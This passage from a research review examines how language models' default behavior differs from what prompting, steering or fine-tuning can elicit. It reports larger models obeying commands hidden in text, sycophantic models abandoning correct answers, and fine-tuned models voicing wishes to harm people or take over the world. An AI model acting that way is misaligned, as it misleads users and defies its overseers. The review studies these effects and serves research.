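| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Use the ordinary meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt injection | Repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
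| Modus tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q, not Q, so not P | Reject it | Imitation |
| Pattern match suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task |
| Negated questions | Answer a question that contains "not" | Answer as if "not" were missing | Distractor task |
| Sig figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that many decimal places | Distractor task |
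| Into the unknown | Choose new information that would explain an event | Choose information already given | Distractor task |
| Hindsight neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive algebra | Solve a new problem | Copy the answer of the last example | Misleading examples |

The hindsight neglect task shows how a more capable model can score worse. In an invented example, a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, takes the bet, and wins. The model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the expected value was $0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 100 = -85$ dollars. In the solved examples earlier in the prompt, however, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome gave the same answers. A weak model learns neither rule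 and guesses. A somewhat stronger one learns the easier rule, judging by the outcome, and then gets the final question wrong nearly every time.

### Curves that turn upward

Accuracy that falls as models grow may recover in still larger ones. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On hindsight neglect, which requires working out the odds, accuracy was 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion. Six tasks followed this U-shaped curve, four kept getting worse with size, and one (repetitive algebra) improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that middle-sized models can do only the distractor task while large ones can ignore it, but they did not test this explanation.

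They also tried three other prompts, which lets us calculate the gap. One added a solved example chosen at random, another added a fixed example, and the third added the same fixed example with its reasoning written out. The table shows the best of the three scores at each size minus the default score. A negative number means that all three did worse than the default. Prompt injection is missing because it isn't scored by accuracy.

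| Task | Default accuracy at 1B, 8B, 62B, 540B (%) | Absolute gap at each size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Into the unknown | 50.4, 49.6, 36.0, 36.7 | 1.8, 5.0, 24.4, 46.7 |
| Redefine | 71.5, 64.7, 56.7, 44.1 | −2.2, 3.5, 10.4, 27.3 |
| Negated questions | 43.7, 46.3, 29.0, 40.0 | 10.0, 9.7, 40.3, 49.0 |
| Sig figs | 40.8, 37.8, 26.8, 59.9 | 0.4, −0.1, 7.7, 14.3 |
| Memo trap | 54.6, 33.5, 31.0, 40.2 | 1.3, 43.6, 59.4, 42.3 |
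| Hindsight neglect | 46.7, 20.0, 44.8, 88.3 | 8.2, 36.5, 46.0, 8.8 |
| Resisting correction | 92.6, 72.8, 76.7, 82.7 | 3.5, 18.1, 22.6, 15.7 |
| Pattern match suppression | 4.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | −2.0, 87.1, 42.0, 52.1 |
| Modus tollens | 100.0, 0.0, 57.7, 76.0 | 0.0, 99.4, 42.1, 24.0 |
| Repetitive algebra | 22.0, 39.9, 44.6, 90.6 | −13.9, 6.1, 6.6, −1.0 |

By default, the 540B model did worse than the 1B model on seven of the ten tasks. With the best prompts, it did better on five of those seven and about the same on modus tollens and redefine. So in most of these cases, the larger model had an ability that its default behavior didn't show.

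Averaged over all ten tasks in the table, the gap is 1 point at 1B parameters, 31 at 8B, 30 at 62B and 28 at 540B, so it widens sharply between 1B and 8B and then stays about the same. On the first four tasks it is widest in the largest model, but on the next five it peaks at 8B or 62B and is lower at 540B. The early jump isn't purely an effect of size, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion.

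Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. Every correct answer in the modus tollens task is "yes", so the 1B model could get its perfect score without any logic, and the 8B model's rise from 0% to 99.4% might come from imitating an example that ends in "yes". The 8B model was not copying the last word alone, though, because the same example without its reasoning left the score at 0%. A handwritten example can also show the model the method. This is less of a concern for negated questions, because a model that can't handle "not" has little to copy from the example.

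GPT-4, a later model, did better on some of these tasks by default. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, but McKenzie and colleagues found that it scored below chance on Memo Trap and did worse than every GPT-3 model.

### Short answers from large models

The contest tasks were designed to trip models up, but *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 points. Large models wrote longer answers to these problems, and Hakim suspected that the extra reasoning led to mistakes.

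To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, with the usual prompt and with one that asked for a short answer. With the short-answer prompt, the large models' score rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' score fell by about 3 points. This reduced the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. With a third prompt, which allowed no explanation, the large models scored 61.7%, so a little reasoning seems to help.

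At face value, 26 points in the large models and none in the small ones is the pattern a widening gap would produce. The results on individual benchmarks fit that pattern less well.

| Benchmark | Inverse problems | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
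| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The two complete reversals, on which the paper's title rests, come from 11 and 13 problems.

A bigger difficulty is that Hakim selected the problems because large models failed on them. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, which tends not to repeat (regression to the mean). For example, a model might face 100 problems, of which 10 are beyond it, and solve 80 of the other 90 under any given wording. If a researcher rewords the 20 problems it failed, and the new wording is no better than the old, the model will still solve about 9 of the 10 that it missed by chance. Its score on those 20 problems will rise from 0% to about 45%. Hakim's models always picked the most likely token, so repeating the same prompt would have repeated the same errors, but changing the prompt can still change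 which problems a model gets wrong.

Hakim had no comparison prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity, so it is unclear how much of the 26 points this explains. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the same selection favored problems on which small models had been lucky, and the small models' scores fell only slightly. But he chose the large models partly because they overexplained the most, and he describes the two-thirds reduction in the small models' lead as an upper bound.

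The prompts also differ in more than length. For multiple-choice questions, the usual prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", while the short version asked for a letter and one sentence. A program looked for the letter and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Hakim checked 200 answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but those answers came from the whole experiment, and the share may be lower among long answers to the 115 problems. On BoolQ, the usual prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". The large models improved only modestly there with the short-answer prompt, and it was the one benchmark where the small models' lead did not shrink. Hakim's explanation is that reading comprehension needs elaboration, but BoolQ's "short" prompt allowed more words than its usual one.

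The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. Hakim defines large models as those with at least 70 billion parameters, but two of the four large models in the experiment have 32 and 67 billion. He also reports 11 models above the cutoff, but his list contains four, all versions of Llama. The experiment is decent evidence that large models can solve many problems they fail by default. To show that this gap grows with size, someone would have to pick the problems using one wording, measure the baseline with another, ask for the same answer format throughout, and compare several sizes from one model family.

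### The same test with pictures

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 open models and looked for subtasks on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family by at least five questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), but in only 9 of the 666 comparisons (1.4%) between the smallest and largest members of a family. In one of the largest reversals, Gemma 3 4B beat the 27B version by 39 points on basic economic principles.

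When Saxena and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. The gap between the larger and smaller models persisted in about a quarter of the 375 cases and reversed in roughly as many. But part of the narrowing came from the smaller model getting worse, which happened in 251 cases. The researchers had picked cases where the larger model did badly and the smaller one did well, so regression to the mean would raise the larger model's score and lower the smaller one's, as observed.

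Whether the larger models had the ability seems to depend on the subject. Only 8% of the cases persisted on the main set of university-level questions, compared with 42% on BLINK, which tests visual perception, often across several images. Step-by-step prompting may have brought out knowledge that the larger models had, but it could help less when a model misperceived the picture. Models in one family sometimes use different components to process images, so some larger versions may actually be worse at perceiving them, and a drop in performance for that reason would not be evidence of hidden ability.

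### Giving in to a hint

Models also give wrong answers that agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user, then asked a question on which that person would have an opinion. Larger models were more likely to give an answer matching the user's views. This is a gap in propensity if the model would have answered differently without the biography.

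In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) gave models 100 long math word problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hinted answer, though it solved only 43 of the problems. GPT-5.1 solved 76 and adopted the hinted answer 8 times. Chang argues that adopting a wrong answer can require ability, because the model has to construct a plausible path from the problem to the wrong number, which GPT-3.5 couldn't do.

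The prompt injection task in the contest gives this idea some support. The smallest models could not repeat or capitalize a sentence. Larger ones could, but still larger ones began to obey commands hidden in the sentence. In both cases the more capable model can fail in more ways, so some of the latent behavior that grows with capability is unwanted.

But Chang's comparison is weak evidence for a trend, because it has only one run per model and the models differ in generation and training as well as, presumably, size. On an easier set of 500 problems, the order was reversed. GPT-3.5 gave in 68% of the time with a direct prompt, GPT-4o 44%, and GPT-5.1 11% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. GPT-3.5 also got only 20.5% of these easier problems right, less than half its score on the hard ones. The prompts probably explain much of that odd result, so the zero in 100 may be due as much to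 the wording as to a lack of ability.

The easier set also gives a rough estimate of the gap. Chang had a second model check whether each final answer followed from the reasoning written before it, without knowing the correct answer, and send back those that didn't. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.0% in GPT-3.5, from 44.5% to 83.5% in GPT-4o and from 84.2% to 90.5% in GPT-5.1, so the gap falls from 54 points to 39 to 6. The GPT-3.5 figure is uncertain, because accuracy reached only about 61–65% in versions that paired the model with a separate judging model, but even those results leave a far wider gap than in GPT-5.1.

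In another of Chang's tests, after a model judged a causal argument, the user said the answer might be wrong and asked the model to think again. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer. In these cases the model clearly had the right answer, because it had just given it.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% |
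| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% |

The rate rises and then falls across three generations of GPT models, and it is almost the same in the cheaper Claude model as in the more expensive one. The developer seems to affect the rate more than capability does.

### False claims and stray words

The text around a question can mislead a model even when no user is pressing for an answer. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Better and Worse with Scale*, using base models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a sentence or a word, such as a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") or a random word ("Calculator."), before a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". They then recorded how much the addition raised a wrong continuation's score, the $z_i$ from which a model calculates its probabilities.

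With $N$ for the number of parameters, the rise in the score followed

$$E(N) = a N^{b},$$

where $b$ was −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words. In the smallest model a false claim raised the score of the wrong answer by 9.69, and in the largest by 2.30. Random words went the other way, from 0.82 to 1.97. Because scores enter the probabilities as exponents, the false claim multiplied the wrong answer's odds, relative to a word whose score had not moved, by about 16,000 in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. For a random word the factor rose from 2.3 to 7.2. A second model family showed the same split.

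Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models are better both at copying whatever appeared earlier and at rejecting text that conflicts with their stored knowledge. A false claim triggers both tendencies, while a random word triggers only copying. This would also help to explain some of the contest's results. A model that rejects Munich because it conflicts with stored knowledge may fail to treat π as 462 for the same reason, so the same tendency would count as an improvement in one test and a failure in the other.

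The growing effect of random words on larger models shows at most a small gap between latent and default behavior. Without added text, the correct answer's score rose steadily with size, so the larger models had the knowledge, and deleting the stray word would be enough to elicit it. But the researchers measured scores for individual words, which can shift a good deal before any answer changes. Even multiplying the odds of "calculator" by seven will rarely make it the model's most likely answer when asked for the capital of Germany.

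### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning usually helps models, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which it makes them less accurate. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities or a few lines of computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, the model considers the simple answer and then returns to the irrelevant details.

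Gema and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also let models choose the length, then compared the short and long answers among five to each question. When DeepSeek R1 chose the length, its accuracy with five distracting statements fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. Longer reasoning may not have caused all of that drop, since a model that is already confused may reason for longer, and R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the length. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is stronger because the decline appeared in both tests.

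The failure appears only on some tasks. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests and declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The probability statements mostly didn't affect OpenAI's o3, though it did worse when they resembled a famous paradox. In another task, the models predicted grades from data that included misleading clues. Longer reasoning led to errors, but a few solved examples largely corrected them, so the models were able to do the task.

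These experiments don't compare sizes within a family, so they can't show whether the gap widens, but they do affect how to measure it. When a model thinks by default, the best way to elicit its ability on a simple question with distracting details, such as counting two pieces of fruit, may be to turn thinking off. An evaluator who only tried adding more thinking would find no gap and would conclude that Claude Opus 4 can't answer such questions reliably.

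## Can larger models be moved further from their default character?

A model's latent behavior may include manners and views as well as the abilities that tests of arithmetic or general knowledge measure. Most assistants are calm, helpful and slightly bland by default, but an instruction, a change to the network's internal activity or further training can push them toward a different character. If larger models have learned a wider range of characters, the same push might move them further. Checking this requires a way to locate the default character and measure the distance from it.

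### Finding the default character inside a network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and answered 240 questions in each, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't. They also recorded the role-playing model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes at each token. Averaging these over the remaining answers for each role gives one point per role in a space with thousands of dimensions.

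Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions in that space accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant toward one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other. The researchers then recorded each model answering the same questions in its default character. On a scale from 0 to 1, this character was only 0.03 from the professional end of the most important direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of the other main directions.

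Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles that it played fully. For any later response with activation $h$, the product $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the model is toward the assistant end. A falling value means that it is moving away from its default.

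### What moves a model along the axis

The most direct way to move a model is to subtract a multiple of $v$ from its activations while it generates text. Lu and colleagues did this with models prompted to play 50 professional roles. Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still described themselves as AI. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

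Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Other models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, so the subject seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

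In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages while keeping the model's activations from falling below a normal level on the axis, Qwen answered more cautiously and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. The model's position on the axis therefore seems to help cause such replies, though this is a single example.

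The axis also has some meaning in base models, as the persona selection model would predict. When Lu and colleagues pushed two such models toward the assistant end, their completions of the sentence "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often and mentioned a religious purpose less often.

Llama, the largest of the three models, was the most likely to give up its identity as an assistant, but this may not be an effect of size. Each model comes from a different developer, so the difference could equally come from training data or post-training. The largest model is also only 2.6 times the size of the smallest. None of the three is a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering.

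Training alone can cause large differences. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each a base model and a further trained version of it. They changed one fact about a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds of each answer moved. Across the pairs, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the effect before it. If models of about the same size can differ this much, testing one model per family shows almost nothing about the effect of size.

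### Political views spread apart

A better comparison uses several sizes from the same family. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models. The test has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. The models answered without a persona and with several political personas. For each condition, the researchers used 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details, at three levels of numerical precision.

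They report how often a model's most likely answer leans in a given political direction. Each statement has two answers in each direction, so answering at random gives 50%. We can calculate from their figures how far a persona moves each model from its default. The table shows the percentage of right-wing economic answers by default and with a libertarian-right persona, then the percentage of authoritarian social answers by default and with an authoritarian-right persona.

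| Model | Right-wing economic answers | Gap | Authoritarian social answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 → 50 | 0 | 50 → 50 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44 → 53 | 9 | 43 → 53 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39 → 81 | 42 | 35 → 76 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 → 85 | 56 | 30 → 81 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45 → 56 | 11 | 45 → 56 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41 → 65 | 24 | 40 → 59 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 35 → 62 | 27 | 36 → 66 | 30 |
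| Qwen 3 32B | 33 → 76 | 43 | 31 → 75 | 44 |

The gap widens with every increase in size, in both families and on both axes. The relative gap widens too. For economic answers, it grows from 17% in Gemma 3 4B to 66% in the 27B model, and from 20% to 57% across the Qwen 3 models. But for stored facts, the relative gap shrinks as Gemma 3 models get larger.

This happens because larger models follow the persona more consistently and their default answers are more consistently left-wing and libertarian. The default of Gemma 3 27B is therefore a worse guide to its range than the default of the 4B model is to its own.

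Part of the trend arises because small models can't do the test. Gemma 3 1B answered at chance with every persona and with no persona, so its apparent centrism is just the result of random answers. But the trend continues among models that can do the test. The gap on economic answers grew by 14 points between 12B and 27B, although the 12B model could already play the personas well. On the test's economic scale from −10 to +10, the 12B model scored −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a believer in free markets. Debevc and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and don't claim a scaling law, because each family has only four sizes.

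For larger models, a persona description of several sentences usually moved the answers further than a short political label did. For models below 8 billion parameters, the length made no difference. An evaluator who used only labels would therefore underestimate the gap most in the larger models.

The authoritarian-left persona was the hardest to elicit. It moved economic answers to the left, but only about half of the answers on the social axis were authoritarian, even in the largest models. Social answers were still more authoritarian than the default, by 5 points in Gemma 3 4B and 23 in Gemma 3 27B, and by 5 and 15 points in the smallest and largest Qwen models. Some of the shortfall may come from the test. Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian socialist, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity. The answer fits the character, but the test counts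 it as libertarian.

These results all concern opinions that a model states in a questionnaire. When the same personas were used to classify texts as hate speech or not, their ideology had only a modest effect on the probabilities assigned. A model that adopts extreme views on request may still classify texts much as it did before.

### A comparison across developers

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models' views on more practical questions. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, for example during civil unrest or after a natural disaster, and had another model rate each reply from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). One system prompt described a staunch defender of individual rights, and another described a staunch defender of government authority.

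In English, the two prompts moved the average rating by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B moved furthest. Its default rating of 2.27 was the second lowest of all the models, but the government prompt raised it almost to 5, so a low default rating did not mean that a model's rating would stay low when prompted. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least and reached only 2.4 with the same prompt.

This ranking doesn't follow size. Gemma 3 27B is far smaller than Qwen 3 235B, which the researchers also tested. The ranking shows that a developer's choices can outweigh any effect of size, but it isn't strong evidence against a trend within families, because the developers trained these models differently and many were already close to the end of the scale. Samway and colleagues suggest that safety training in English may explain why Claude resisted, since Claude was easier to move in the other languages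 tested.

### Quality of work moves less

Other experiments change a model's personality and then test how well the model performs. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues changed personality without using prompts. They identified neurons that were more active in text high or low in one of five personality traits, such as extraversion or openness. During testing, they amplified the neurons for the trait they wanted and suppressed the opposing ones.

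In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this continued to have a large effect on IFEval, a test of whether replies follow precise instructions. On reasoning and mathematics problems, the effect was largest at 7B and close to noise at 14B. Chen and colleagues conclude that style stays flexible in larger models while reasoning becomes more robust. But only the 14B result supports the claim about reasoning, because the effect grew with size before it fell.

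It is also doubtful how much of this concerns personality. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Since high and low extraversion both made the models better at following instructions, extraversion itself is unlikely to be the cause. Part of the effect must come from disturbing the network, whatever the trait. IFEval is also a poor measure of style, because a reply can meet a word limit in any tone.

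The same problem affects a more striking comparison. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered models toward seven traits, including evil, humorous and optimistic, while they answered school exam questions. For each trait $t$, they subtracted the average activation in replies with the opposite trait from the average in replies with the trait. They then added twice the resulting vector $v_t$ to the activations halfway through the network:

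$$\tilde{h} = h + 2v_t.$$

GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1. Steering toward a trait changed the grade by an average of 0.172 in Qwen 3 4B but only 0.021 in Qwen 3 32B. The humorous setting lowered the 4B model's grade by 0.42. None of the 14 settings, which covered each trait and its opposite, had a statistically significant effect on the 32B model.

The grades measure the quality of the exam answers, so they don't show that the larger model's character moved only an eighth as far. A model could become much funnier and still explain a cell membrane correctly. In the small model, steering toward "serious" and "factual" also lowered the grades, and some answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. Wu and Henriksson compare the steering more to a disturbance of the network than to a controlled change of style.

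The two models may not have been pushed equally hard either. The researchers used the same multiplier for both but, unlike Lu and colleagues, did not rescale the vectors to each model's usual level of activity. Each vector comes from the model's own activations, which corrects for some of the difference. A proper comparison of distances would require rating how evil or humorous each model had become, then comparing grades at equal ratings.

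The size of the change also depends on the subject. In Qwen 3 32B, the average change was 0.105 on questions about literature and language and 0.010 on science questions. Science questions have a fixed answer, while a literary argument leaves more room for a character to affect the content. If larger models are hard to disturb mainly on questions with one right answer, tests of mathematics and science will miss most of the change.

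### Staying in character

A model that gives one good reply in character may not be able to stay in character through a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional personas, including the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, and talked with them for more than 100 rounds. Six of the models formed three pairs of a small and a large model from the same family, such as Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

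Every model lost some of its persona as the conversation went on, especially when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans. As the personas faded, the replies became more like those of the same model without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost significantly less of their personas, after allowing for differences between model families and between personas.

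Models playing a character generally followed instructions less well than the same models did by default, but this difference was smaller in larger models. The difference in how they handled unsafe requests was also smaller. Together with the political results, this suggests that a persona can change more of what a larger model says while interfering less with how well it performs tasks. An evaluator who tracks only accuracy could therefore conclude that personas hardly change larger models, even when the models' stated views have changed a lot.

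### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's character without any persona in the prompt. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The data didn't mention violence or power, but in response to unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

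*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance and then asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

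The gap here is between the default rate of such answers, which is close to zero, and the rate after fine-tuning, which serves as the elicited rate. Unlike light fine-tuning for a hidden skill, this training used thousands of examples, which could teach a model a great deal. But the examples never contained the threats or the schemes, so those must have come from somewhere else.

### How severity depends on size

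In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the largest comparison of model sizes, testing GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies of each open model on secure and insecure code, and repeated nearly all of these runs with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

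A judging model scored each completion from 0 (worst) to 10 (fully aligned). Severity is the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training, which removes the general loss of alignment that almost any fine-tuning can cause. The table shows the average across runs for each open model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Severity | Runs with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
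| Qwen 3 4B, post-trained | 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8 | 0.07 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 8 | 0.20 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −0.97 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen 3 30B, base | 30 | 0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen 3 30B, post-trained | 30 | 0.27 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 70 | 1.53 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, post-trained | 70 | −0.02 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.23 | 0 of 2 |
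| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 1.12 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, base | 671 | 1.82 | 1 of 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, post-trained | 671 | 3.74 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-4o, which outsiders estimate at 200 billion parameters, had a severity of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67 ($p = 0.012$).

That figure depends heavily on the largest models. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the severities in the table give a correlation of only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the whole trend may come from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families. Insecure training seemed to improve GPT-OSS-20B's behavior, but the effect was not significant in either run. The only significant reversal was in one of the two runs of Llama 3.3 70B.

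Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It found no significant effect of size, though larger models were slightly less misaligned ($p = 0.07$). The study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, so it is weak evidence that size doesn't matter in this range. Both results would make sense if the effect of insecure code appears only above a certain model size, which Schreiber and Goldstein put at around 200 billion parameters.

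The threshold, if there is one, depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on insecure code caused no misalignment in Qwen 3 32B, but training on harmful medical advice caused it in about 42% of answers, compared with 0–9% in the 8B version. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90.

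The medical result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Training a model to give reckless advice about patients overlaps with what the test measures, since some of the test sentences are about human safety. The trend may partly reflect larger models learning more from the same examples. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave these models TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which is less closely related to the training. Larger models lost more accuracy on that test too ($r = 0.72$), so the overlap doesn't fully explain the effect.

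### Does fine-tuning select a character or cause damage?

There are two main explanations of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may raise the weight of a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model implies, in which case the misconduct was already latent. Or fine-tuning may damage whatever keeps the model well behaved, so that it gives bad answers without playing any particular character. In that case, the training may have created much of the misconduct.

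The best evidence for selection comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and steered the model with each.

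One feature, called the "toxic persona", had the most influence. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers used only steering strengths that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Random damage would be unlikely to produce fluent, consistently malicious answers, or to disappear when one feature is subtracted.

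Other results suggest that the character was already there. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. The reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, but it produced broad misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. In GPT-4o, about 200 good examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code. So few examples seem unlikely to repair damaged internal mechanisms, but they could plausibly shift the balance between characters.

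The main evidence for damage is that misalignment tends to appear after a model has learned most of its training task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models throughout training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the parameters, to 3% of the default. This preserved 97.7% of the skill and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. They conclude that training a model for too long causes the misalignment, and they suggest that it does so by eroding the alignment the model started with.

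Late onset doesn't rule out selection, however. Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of one in a million, and each training example is twice as likely to come from it as from the ordinary assistant. By Bayes' rule, its weight rises to about 0.1% after 10 examples, 51% after 20 and 99.9% after 30. A model could therefore learn the task long before its character visibly changed.

The evidence of erosion is mixed too. Models with better initial behavior lost more of it when trained on insecure code ($r = -0.60$), but initial behavior did not predict severity, the extra harm from insecure code compared with secure code ($r = -0.15$). Well-behaved models may lose more good behavior from any fine-tuning. If insecure code mainly undid post-training, base models should show the least effect. That was true of DeepSeek, but the base versions of the 30B Qwen and 70B Llama models were affected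 more.

Losing safety training doesn't seem to explain the misalignment either. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. One of their results does support a role for damage to the model. When they fine-tuned on text written by people instead of a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

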